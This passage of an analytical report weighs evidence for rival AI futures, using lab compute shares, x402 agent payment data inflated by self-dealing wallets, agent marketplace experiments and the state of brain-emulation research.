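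A change in OpenAI's share of the world's compute could take about two years to detect. Its share at the end of 2025 could have been from 8% to 18%, if we combine the low estimate of its compute with the high estimate of the world's, and the reverse. If its share started at 11% and its compute grew a third faster than the world's each year, the share would reach 15% after one year, still within that range, and 20% after two. The trend may be clear somewhat earlier, because some errors affect every year in the same way. For example, if OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling equipment, all the estimates are too high but the growth rate is about right.

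How a lab uses its chips matters as much as how many it has. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, after devoting more of it to research in 2024. If a lab's share of total compute grows because millions of people want its products, that fits the AI services view quite well, even if the lab becomes very large. Growth in its share would be much harder to explain as ordinary business if the lab were also moving chips from paying customers to research.

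A stable oligopoly should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely a singleton is, because it could last for decades in a services economy or until a few months before one project gained a decisive lead. Suppose an observer gives a singleton a 20% chance and thinks two more years of the same three leaders are equally likely whether or not one is coming. Seeing those two years leaves the estimate at 20%. Now suppose one project's share of compute in use doubles within three years and no rival keeps pace. If this has a 30% chance of happening when a singleton is coming and a 5% chance otherwise, the estimate rises to 60%. These probabilities are guesses, but even with fairly large errors in them, the second signal would still be more informative than the first.

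The two largest independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have so far been moving closer together in compute spending. In 2025, Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, and Anthropic's third-quarter spending was almost 80% of that average. OpenAI probably spent more than its average that quarter, so the true ratio may be lower, but it would have to be below 42% for the relative gap to have widened.

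## How much do AI agents trade with one another?

Market shares show what customers buy from each AI company, but not whether AI services buy from one another. Trade between agents is evidence about who owns the services. If many owners supply bounded services, an agent working for one owner will often need to buy another owner's service. An organisation that owns all the agents can assign them work without having them pay each other. Such trade is weak evidence about what kind of mind does the work, since copied human minds would hire one another too.

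In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if markets are so good at organising work. His answer was that using a market has its own costs, such as finding a seller, agreeing on a price and checking the result. Managing work inside a firm also costs something. A company should therefore buy from an outsider when

outside price + cost of trading < cost of doing the work itself + cost of managing it

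Suppose, with invented prices, that an outside agent charges a company 3 cents to check a document. The company's own agent could do it for 4 cents, plus half a cent for managing the work. Buying saves money if trading costs less than 1.5 cents. If the cost of using the company's own agent falls from 4 cents to 2, with the same management cost, buying is more expensive even if trading is free.

A lot of real trade would therefore show that outsiders are better or cheaper by more than the cost of dealing with them. A lack of trade is harder to interpret, because one company may be able to do everything well, or paying outsiders may be too much trouble.

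### How an agent pays

Card payments usually carry a fixed fee, which can be larger than the price of a single web search or database query. Several companies have therefore developed ways for software to make tiny payments. The most widely used open one is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from a code that web engineers set aside in the 1990s for a "Payment Required" message and then hardly used. A purchase has five steps:

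1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a page of data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer exactly that amount, then repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain (a public shared ledger) and pays the network's processing fee.
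5. The server sends the data.

Agents nearly always pay in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. The agent's owner puts some into a wallet beforehand, and nobody has to approve each purchase. Each completed payment on the ledger is called a settlement. *A402* (2026), which proposes a replacement, points out that facilitators pass on payments without checking that the seller delivered anything.

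The main rivals to x402 are Google's AP2, which verifies that a user authorised a purchase; ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, which lets people buy inside a chat; Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, for cards; and MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, which also handles payments between machines. Researchers concentrate on x402 because its payments are public.

### Most of the payments stay in the family

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics company Chainalysis for Base, the blockchain that carries much of the x402 traffic. The total number of x402 payments on Base rose from about 1,500 by the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million a little over a year later. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents.

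*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined almost the same number of payments and reached a very different conclusion. It found 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. It counted a payment only if it left the right kind of authorisation record and came through one of 30 known facilitators.

The usual signs of fake trading don't work for AI agents. Investigators look for activity at machine speed, identical amounts, and many wallets with a single source of money, but an honest agent also acts at machine speed and pays fixed prices, and the company that runs it may fund thousands of wallets from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group that sent it. They treated wallets as a group if the same source had funded them and that source paid almost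 nobody else, or if their addresses shared a pattern that was very unlikely to arise by chance. They left out exchanges and other services that fund large numbers of unrelated people.

| Category | Where the money went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | Back to the same wallet, or around a group that no money left | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | To another wallet in the same linked group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
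| Unattributed | Outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Fictitious and internal payments together make up 85% of the payments counted. Most of the fictitious ones came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest linked group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address. Of the $415,765 that arrived there, 98% went back to the wallet that had funded the group, so the payments cost the group only about $6,900.

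Internal payments can be honest. A platform may hold its customers' wallets and use transfers between them as its own bookkeeping, possibly for real work. But such transfers are no more evidence of a market than entries in a bank's internal accounts. Some groupings could also be wrong. When Ling and colleagues gave the benefit of the doubt to every group linked by only one kind of evidence, the combined share fell from 85% to 72%.

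They put independent demand between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything they could not prove fictitious. The lower figure includes only unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. True demand is probably higher than that, because the lower figure leaves out honest sellers who aren't in the catalogue. But it could also be lower, because a seller could have paid itself from a wallet the researchers didn't link to it.

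Anyone could reproduce the entire count for about $356,000 in network fees (a central estimate, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000), or a quarter of a cent per payment. The facilitators pay these fees, so the people generating the payments pay almost nothing. Those people also have a reason to generate them, since public rankings list services by number of payments and some cryptocurrency projects advertise their volume. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each settlement, and payments began their longest steep fall. Some of the linked groups were shutting down at about the same time, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

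An analyst could have noticed that something was wrong even without tracing the money. Between October and December 2025, the number of paying wallets fell from about 175,000 to 47,000, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. Real adoption usually brings in more buyers. Chainalysis highlights other signs of growth. It found that about 90% of active wallets in its sample received more money within 30 days, and that new wallets typically began spending within 18 minutes of their first deposit. These signs are less useful because wallets that someone keeps topping up to pay themselves would show the same pattern.

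The number of listings also overstated the number of sellers. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base, but they had only 811 distinct payment recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two recipients accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them.

Counting wallets instead of owners also lowers the concentration index. Ling and colleagues calculated an index of 292 for the 129 wallets through which facilitators send payments, which suggests a very competitive market. But facilitators can use many wallets, and Coinbase alone handled 64% of the payments. The index is about 4,400 when calculated by facilitator.

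The payments also showed little sign of the division of labour that the theory of agent economies predicts, in which one agent hires a second, which hires a third. Money mostly went from a set of payers to a single recipient, and different recipients shared almost no customers. This suggests that few agents on Base were paying specialists who in turn paid others for part of the work. It doesn't prove that the trade is fake, because an ordinary shop's payments look similar.

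### Why the totals disagree

Other analysts give totals from $1.6 million to $2.6 billion. They cover different periods and networks, and they don't all count the same thing.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) starts with 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total. Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million of likely commerce. This screen is easier to pass than Ling and colleagues' test, because an address paid by 337 linked wallets appears to have 337 buyers.

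Hodge then estimated how much of the remaining commerce came from AI agents. A simple program that buys the same data every hour leaves the same kind of record as an agent, so he used two tests. The permissive test counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer had either bought from more than one seller or joined a public register of agents. Using these tests, Hodge classed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the commerce as agentic, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. He acknowledges that this may be too low, because an agent with one job might pay the same price to the same seller every time.

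Ling and colleagues' question is more useful for telling the futures apart. If a company's simple program regularly buys from an independent AI service, that supports the services view even though no agent chose the seller. Payments among a thousand sophisticated agents acting for a single owner don't support it.

The largest total, $2.59 billion for August 2026, comes from another analytics company. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment on five networks that used the same type of signed authorisation, whether or not it came through a known x402 facilitator. Shops, exchanges and people who move their own savings use these authorisations too. One contract that transfers money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the total. Without it, the total was $317 million, most of which still had nothing to do with agents. Ling and colleagues' total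 would also have been much larger, $772 million instead of $44 million, if they had not required a known facilitator.

Two analyses with commercial sponsors also tried to remove fake payments. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which draws on research that Visa paid for, reports $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments up to 21 April 2026. The number of payments is so high that the filter probably kept many that Ling and colleagues would call internal. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported in the press, about $3 million in blockchain records, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that traded with themselves or passed money in circles. Levine works for a cryptocurrency investor, which makes such a low figure more credible.

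| Source | Period | Starting total | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 280 days to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 to $20.3 million of independent demand |
| Hodge | May 2025 to about September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million of likely commerce, of which $0.15 to $1.9 million looked agentic |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million without one contract |
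| Levine | 30 days | $24 million | $1.6 million |

No total is complete. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports a busy month on a network that Ling and colleagues, Hodge and Bitquery all leave out. The sources also conflict on Solana. Bitquery thinks that, of the networks, Solana most resembles a real market, because no seller received more than 5.4% of the tiny payments it counted there on one day in August. Ling and colleagues found that one recipient received 65% of Solana's x402 payments over the 280 days they studied. Both could be right, because Bitquery included tiny payments from any sponsor and Ling and colleagues included only those from known facilitators, but neither figure is reliable enough to settle the disagreement.

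Bitquery's most useful figures show how many sellers stay in business. Of roughly 80,600 addresses that received a payment on Base in July, fewer than 6% received another in August. Most were probably experiments. About three-quarters of the 1,341 addresses that received at least ten payments in July were still trading a month later, as were 97% of the 95 busiest. A market with about a thousand regular sellers is small but could be real. But regular payments don't prove that a seller has independent customers. One wallet on Base paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, about three times a second, and these figures would count that address as a regular seller.

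### Can an agent tell whom to trust?

Finding a trustworthy partner is one of Coase's costs of trading. A public register called ERC-8004 is supposed to lower that cost by giving agents an identity and a record of customer ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the register on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents were registered, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file with at least one working service.

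The ratings were also unreliable, because between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like coordinated fake accounts. When Xiong and colleagues removed those reviewers' ratings on Base, 87% of the rated agents had none left. Inventing or ruining a reputation there typically cost about a quarter of a cent. An agent using this register would still have to check a stranger's work itself, so its owner might find it cheaper to do the job in-house. The register's unreliability also affects Hodge's strict test, which accepts registration as partial evidence that a payer is an agent.

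### Agents in experimental markets

Experiments can show how agents trade when researchers know who owns each one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, built a simulated market in which 100 customers' agents ordered from 300 businesses' agents. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

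U = V × F − P

where V is what the order was worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it didn't. If a meal is worth $40, the right one at $18 scores 22 and the wrong one at $15 scores −15.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, the agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. They did worse with ordinary search, and longer lists of results lowered scores further. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the total score fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed.

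When three identical businesses made offers, the agents also accepted the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their food. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be less likely to take the first offer. But if the tendency persists, agent trade could favour companies that can afford the fastest computers, even in markets with hundreds of sellers.

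In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each for a Claude agent to spend, and the employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard that the buyer already owned. Afterwards, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

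Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. People hardly noticed them, and 11 of the 28 who had Opus in one version and Haiku in the other preferred their results with Haiku.

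Project Deal had 69 independent traders but only one supplier of agents. Payment records alone would make it look like a thriving market and would not show that every trader depended on Anthropic. If better models reliably get better prices, traders have a reason to switch to the best model. That means more trade between owners could increase concentration among model suppliers.

In later experiments, sales or profits were concentrated among some of the agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) uses AI agents to repeat an experiment first run with human volunteers, in which sellers know more than their customers. About 50% to 60% of the human sellers took part in the market. Nearly all the agents usually did, but a smaller number of sellers got most of the business. In *Market-Bench* (2026), 20 agents traded eight kinds of goods over six rounds. A few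 kept increasing their capital while most struggled to break even.

These markets were small and brief, and none of them let new competitors enter in response to high profits. The design of *BazaarBench* (2026) could test the effect of better models over a longer period. It simulates 30 days of second-hand trade between 100 agents, with goods drawn from more than 20,000 eBay listings, and then changes the model behind only 20 of the agents.

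### What public payments leave out

Blockchain records miss most of the ways an agent can spend money. Visa expects larger purchases, such as flights, to stay on cards, and a personal agent like OpenAI's dots can buy things through accounts its user already has. Businesses often pay for software by subscription. Even the x402 sellers Levine names as examples, which offer services such as web scraping (automatically copying data from web pages) and image generation, accept cards. Dune's public dataset, *Agentic Payments*, includes MPP payments only when they settle on a blockchain, although MPP supports other methods.

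The largest omission is probably trade that is billed monthly. When one company's agent calls another company's model, the supplier usually records the use and charges the agent's owner later, so the trade never appears as a payment by an agent. Coase's question concerns this kind of trade between services. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, more than 380 times the value of all the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted in 280 days. Much of that revenue came from people using Claude directly, but even 1% of the total would be almost four times the value of the x402 payments.

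Work that agents do for one another inside a company also goes unrecorded. It isn't trade, so it shouldn't be in the total, but without it we can't tell how the share of work that companies buy from outsiders is changing. Suppose agents at one company need 100 tasks done a day and pay outsiders to do ten of them. A year later they need 1,000 done and pay outsiders to do 30. Outside purchases have tripled, but their share has fallen from 10% to 3%. An analyst who saw only the payments would think the company was relying more on the market, when it was doing a larger share of its work itself.

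### Better things to count

The number of x402 payments is one of the least reliable signals, because it costs almost nothing to inflate and the people who can inflate it often benefit from doing so. The amount of proven trade is a more reliable measure. That amount is small, but this is weak evidence against the services view because so much trade happens outside x402, x402 is less than two years old, and sellers may find monthly bills more convenient.

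Payments between agents with different owners would be a much better measure. Tracking them would require payment companies to check who controls each account, as banks already do for their business customers. Analysts could also count sellers with repeat buyers, such as those with at least ten independently owned customers who each bought in two separate months. Someone could still fake this, but they would need many separate identities and have to keep the scheme going.

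Fees make faking more expensive as well. Bitquery found one payment processor on Base that charged a 1% fee on $5.3 million in payments to 26 merchants in August. Faking $1 million of sales through that processor would cost a merchant $10,000. The same checkout system holds the buyer's money until the sale is complete and records refunds, of which there were only 70 in about 168,000 sales. Most of these purchases may have been made by people rather than agents, but a similar system for agents would produce far better evidence than free payments do.

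To compare these signals, suppose an observer thinks a singleton and a world of many independent AI services are equally likely. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Observation over the next two years | Probability if independent services are coming | Probability if a singleton is coming | Updated estimate for services |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of x402 payments grows tenfold | 0.80 | 0.75 | 52% |
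| Proven trade on blockchains stays small | 0.80 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Sellers with independent repeat buyers grow tenfold | 0.40 | 0.15 | 73% |

The result for repeat buyers would be even stronger evidence if the sellers used models from several suppliers, because Project Deal shows that a market of independent traders can run entirely on one company's technology.

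## How close is the emulation of brains?

An emulation economy first needs a working copy of a human brain, so brain research is a better indicator of that future than payments between agents, which show little about what kind of mind does the work.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model that matches only a brain's outputs a simulation rather than an emulation. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary may learn to imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it will probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

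To build an emulation, researchers need to record how neurons behave in a living brain, map how they connect, and run a model that combines the two, usually with a body to control. All three abilities have improved a lot since 2008, when Bostrom and Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for the field, but recording is the furthest behind.

### Recording a living brain

Recordings help researchers set a model's unknown values, such as how strongly one neuron excites another, and test whether the finished model predicts activity they didn't use to build it. But no team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch every spike (a neuron's brief electrical pulse). The table gives the position in September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

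| Animal | Neurons | Best recording at one time | Best map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 300 | About half the neurons | Complete, for several animals |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, too slow to catch spikes | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million neurons, twice a second | 0.2% of the brain |
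| Human | 86 billion | About 100 neurons from one probe | About a millionth of the brain |

The usual way to record large numbers of neurons is to make active cells glow under a microscope. This method typically takes between one and 30 images a second, but some fly neurons can fire over 200 times a second. Brain tissue also scatters light, so microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep in a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

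Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to work out how the neurons behave from their shapes, connections and molecules. This may be feasible, since in one part of the mouse brain the size of a synapse (the junction between two neurons) reliably predicts its strength. But when researchers activated the worm's neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested. A wiring map also doesn't show the chemicals through which neurons communicate outside the synapses.

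### Mapping the connections

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. Researchers can make one only from a dead brain. They preserve the tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a single tracing error can join the rest of it to the wrong cell.

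Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, which took 15 years and appeared in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation. Recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. The cost has fallen 165-fold in 39 years, halving about every 5.3 years.

At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. If the cost keeps halving at a steady rate, the wait until a map is affordable is

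years = halving time × log₂(cost today / affordable cost)

The table uses $1 billion as the affordable cost and compares the past rate with one about five times as fast. The last two rows start from $400 per neuron, for reasons explained below.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost per neuron needed to reach $1 billion | $14 | 1.2 cents |
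| Wait if the cost halves every 5.3 years | 15 years | 69 years |
| Wait if the cost halves every year | 3 years | 13 years |
| Starting from $400, halving every 5.3 years | 25 years | 80 years |
| Starting from $400, halving every year | 5 years | 15 years |

The past rate is a rough guide, because it comes from two points almost forty years apart and from different animals. The $1 billion limit is also arbitrary, and a company that expected to run millions of copies of one scanned worker might pay far more. A $100 billion budget would cut the wait for a human map at $100 per neuron from 69 years to 34 at the past rate, and from 13 years to about six at the faster one.

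Mammalian neurons will probably cost more to proofread than fish neurons, because they are larger and have more complicated shapes. Correcting just the nearby branches of one difficult neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. That costs around $400 if proofreaders earn $10 an hour, and a customer might pay a reconstruction service up to $1,000. Most mouse neurons are outside the cortex and may be easier, which would make $400 too high an average. But at $400 each, proofreading only the 8.6 million neurons in the main part of the cortex would still cost $3.4 billion.

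Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and billions of dollars. They cite an estimate that proofreading alone could cost upwards of $1 billion at current rates, so the lower end must assume much cheaper methods. They give no total for a human programme, but they cite an estimate that scanning one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At their price of $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion, excluding proofreading.

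The images of a human brain would also take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression may make this manageable, since one method shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the tracing.

### Running the model

One modern graphics chip can run a simple model of a fly's entire brain. It could also do the calculations for a simple model of a mouse brain, but it doesn't have the one to two terabytes of memory that model needs. The largest chip that Zanichelli and colleagues consider has 288 gigabytes, so the model would need between four and seven of them for memory alone. Moving data between chips is also a growing problem, because every two years peak calculating speed has tripled while the speed of connections between chips has grown only 1.4-fold.

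Nobody knows how much detail a faithful model needs. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues consider two scenarios, and even the more complex one leaves out lasting changes to synapses, so an emulation built that way could not form new memories.

Lack of data is a more basic limit than lack of chips. Very few datasets contain both a map of an animal's brain and a recording of that same brain's activity. Different settings of a model can also produce the same activity, so matching a recording doesn't prove that the settings are right. One team has run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics chips at about a hundredth of natural speed. But the team estimated the connections from medical scans in which each point covers 27 cubic millimetres. The number of simulated neurons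 is therefore a very poor measure of progress.

### The simulated fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The company originally described the fly as a complete brain emulation in a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims.

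The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar or dust, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which follows the connectome of a real fly.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body.
4. These commands steer a virtual body with 87 joints, and its movement changes what the fly senses next.

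A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon Systems' team used only a few and set by hand how strongly each should affect movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Visual signals enter the brain model but hardly influence what the simulated fly does, so Eon calls them "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

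Independent scientists soon tested how much the virtual fly's walking proved. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. After training by trial and error, the model's 300 or so neurons could make the fly walk. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, said that any random network connected in this way might do the same. Eon hadn't published enough detail to show that its model was better than a random one. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the model was not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a "digital twin".

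This criticism undermines the walking more than the brain model. Shiu and colleagues published that model in 2024, before giving it a body. They adjusted a single number, the overall strength of the synapses, and the model's predictions then agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mainly on feeding and grooming. This is evidence that wiring explains some behaviour. Shiu co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report* with four others and owns shares in Eon, but other researchers can repeat the experiments. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) misreports the 91% as the accuracy of the virtual fly's behaviour, which makes the March demonstration look much better tested than it was.

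### A map of the whole nervous system

Eon's fly had a brain but no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* presents the first finished map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with the brain and nerve cord from the same animal. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Janelia, the University of Cambridge and Google spent ten years on the map, which covers 166,700 neurons. Researchers can now follow a signal from the eyes through the brain to the neurons that control the legs.

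The map appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026, but the team had already released the data in 2025, so the two count as one advance. Proofreading took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron, compared with 40 hours for a difficult mouse neuron. The map is still incomplete at the finest level, since only 40.1% of the mapped connections join two proofread neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies.

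Within two days of publication, a graduate student used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to connect the map to a fly in the video game Minecraft. Others soon had the fly's nervous system playing more games and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the music game Beat Saber, for example, had been trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

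### A digital brain that is not an emulation

Stanford University's plan for a "digital brain" made the news in November 2026. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each on a new area of mental function. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to scenes, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced, while scanners outside the head record their brain activity. Researchers will use the recordings to build a model that predicts how the human brain responds. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that collecting the data will take five years, and notes doubts about whether the model is feasible or useful.

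The project could be valuable to medicine without bringing an emulation economy closer. One of its two methods is magnetic resonance imaging, which typically measures slow changes in blood flow averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons. A model trained on such data could predict a person's responses very well without containing the connections that produce them, much as the diary model can imitate a writer. Both Stanford's model and Eon's fly have been called digital twins, but only Eon's uses an animal's actual wiring. An analyst should therefore classify a project by the measurements that went into its model, not by its name.

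### Can AI speed this up in time?

AI is already making mapping faster. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a system called PATHFINDER increased the amount of proofreading done in a given time 84-fold on one set of high-quality images. They also cite an estimate that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost of a mapping project. If it makes up exactly 95% and becomes 84 times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of

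1/(0.05 + 0.95/84) ≈ 16

A mouse connectome would then cost about $430 million instead of $7 billion, and a human one about $530 billion instead of $8.6 trillion. If the same gain holds for whole brains, a mouse connectome could be affordable many years earlier than the past trend suggests. A human connectome would cost $430 billion even if proofreading were free, because people would still have to prepare and scan the tissue.

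AI helps unevenly with brain emulation. It cut the programming for the Minecraft fly to two days, but the map of the fly's brain had taken ten years to make. Individuals are becoming able to run simple models on maps that large institutions have already made, but 新智元 goes too far in concluding that whole-brain emulation is coming within their reach. AI can analyse recordings and suggest experiments, but it can't recover activity that no instrument has measured. Scanning a mouse brain would take about twenty of today's fastest electron microscopes four years, and going faster would require building more of them.

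AI also speeds up the development of engineered AI, which competes with emulation. Even if mapping costs halved every year, the cost of a human connectome would not fall to $1 billion until around 2040, and researchers would still need to turn the connectome into a working mind. For emulations to do most of the work before engineered AI does, AI would have to speed up brain research far more than it speeds up AI research, or something would have to hold engineered AI back for a long time. The 3% chance that forecasters gave Hanson of winning his bet with Barnett still looks reasonable.

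A very capable AI might solve emulation quickly, but by then it could probably do the emulations' jobs itself. People might still want emulations for medicine, for research or to survive death. The first human emulation would therefore be weak evidence for an emulation economy if it arrived after other AI had taken over most work.

### Milestones in order

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying small animals in great detail before attempting mammals. Combining their advice with the criticism of Eon's fly gives the following sequence.

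| Milestone | Position in late 2026 | What reaching it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Record nearly every neuron in a small animal | About half in the worm | Models can face a complete test |
| Map and record the same whole animal, with its molecules labelled | Partial datasets only | Researchers can learn how structure determines activity |
| Emulate a worm, fish or fly that learns | Not reached | Copying a brain can reproduce more than fixed reactions |
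| Map a whole mouse brain | 0.2% mapped, with projects aiming for 2–3% | Mapping works at the scale of a mammal |
| Emulate a mouse that remembers what the original learned | Not reached | A scan can preserve an individual's memories |
| Map a whole human brain | About a millionth mapped | The main physical obstacle has gone |
| Emulate a person who can work more cheaply than other AI | Not reached | An emulation economy could begin |

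The order is not strict. A well-funded team could map a mouse brain before anyone has emulated a fly that learns, because mapping a brain doesn't require understanding how it works. Eon plans to move to the mouse, which has about 560 times as many neurons as its fly model, according to Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI*.

The third milestone needs a precise test, since a walking fly persuaded so many people. Real worms learn to avoid a smell they associate with harm, and an emulated worm should do the same without anyone programming the response. It should also predict what happens when researchers silence neurons they didn't use to build the model. And it should do better than a model with random connections and the same amount of training, a comparison missing from Eon's demonstration.

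The mouse emulation is the most important milestone to watch, because Zanichelli and colleagues think it would probably trigger massive investment in human emulation. Fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on the field's goals. A sudden rise in that number, or an order for hundreds of fast microscopes, could be visible years before any result.

### How far to trust these signals

Brain maps are hard to fake because they take years of physical work and, when the data are public, other laboratories can check them. Videos and company announcements are much easier to inflate, although in Eon's case outside scientists produced a good test within two weeks.

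The later milestones also point specifically to an emulation economy, since neither a singleton nor an economy of AI services requires anyone to copy a brain. The earlier ones are less specific because governments pay for brain maps to understand disease. Suppose an observer gives an emulation economy a 5% chance. Another emulated fly that walks might have a 95% chance of appearing if that future is coming and a 90% chance otherwise, so seeing one would leave the estimate at about 5%. An emulated mouse that kept the original animal's memories might have a 40% chance of appearing by 2035 if that future is coming and a 5% chance otherwise, so seeing one would raise the estimate to about 30%. These numbers are guesses, and the mouse would be weaker evidence if engineered AI had already replaced most workers.

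Missing milestones are also informative, because emulating a human brain requires a detailed scan of one, and no simulation can replace that scan. Brain research also gives earlier warning than wages or economic growth, which would change only once emulations were in the workforce.

The warning could still be short, because a method that worked for a mouse might need mainly money and machines to work for a person. Those machines might not be electron microscopes. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells, so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve individual synapses. One team enlarged mouse tissue about 16-fold and traced its neurons with a standard microscope. The method is still far slower than the best electron microscopes, but Zanichelli and colleagues think faster optics could make it as fast. If that happened, the cost of a map could drop suddenly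 instead of halving every few years, and an analyst who tracked only orders for electron microscopes would miss it.

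## Are governments moving towards central control of AI?

Governments could create a singleton, for example by treaty, without changing anything inside the AI industry, so brain maps, payment records and market shares might all fail to reveal it. Under Bostrom's definition, a world government or a self-enforcing set of rules would count as a singleton, even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still competed for customers.

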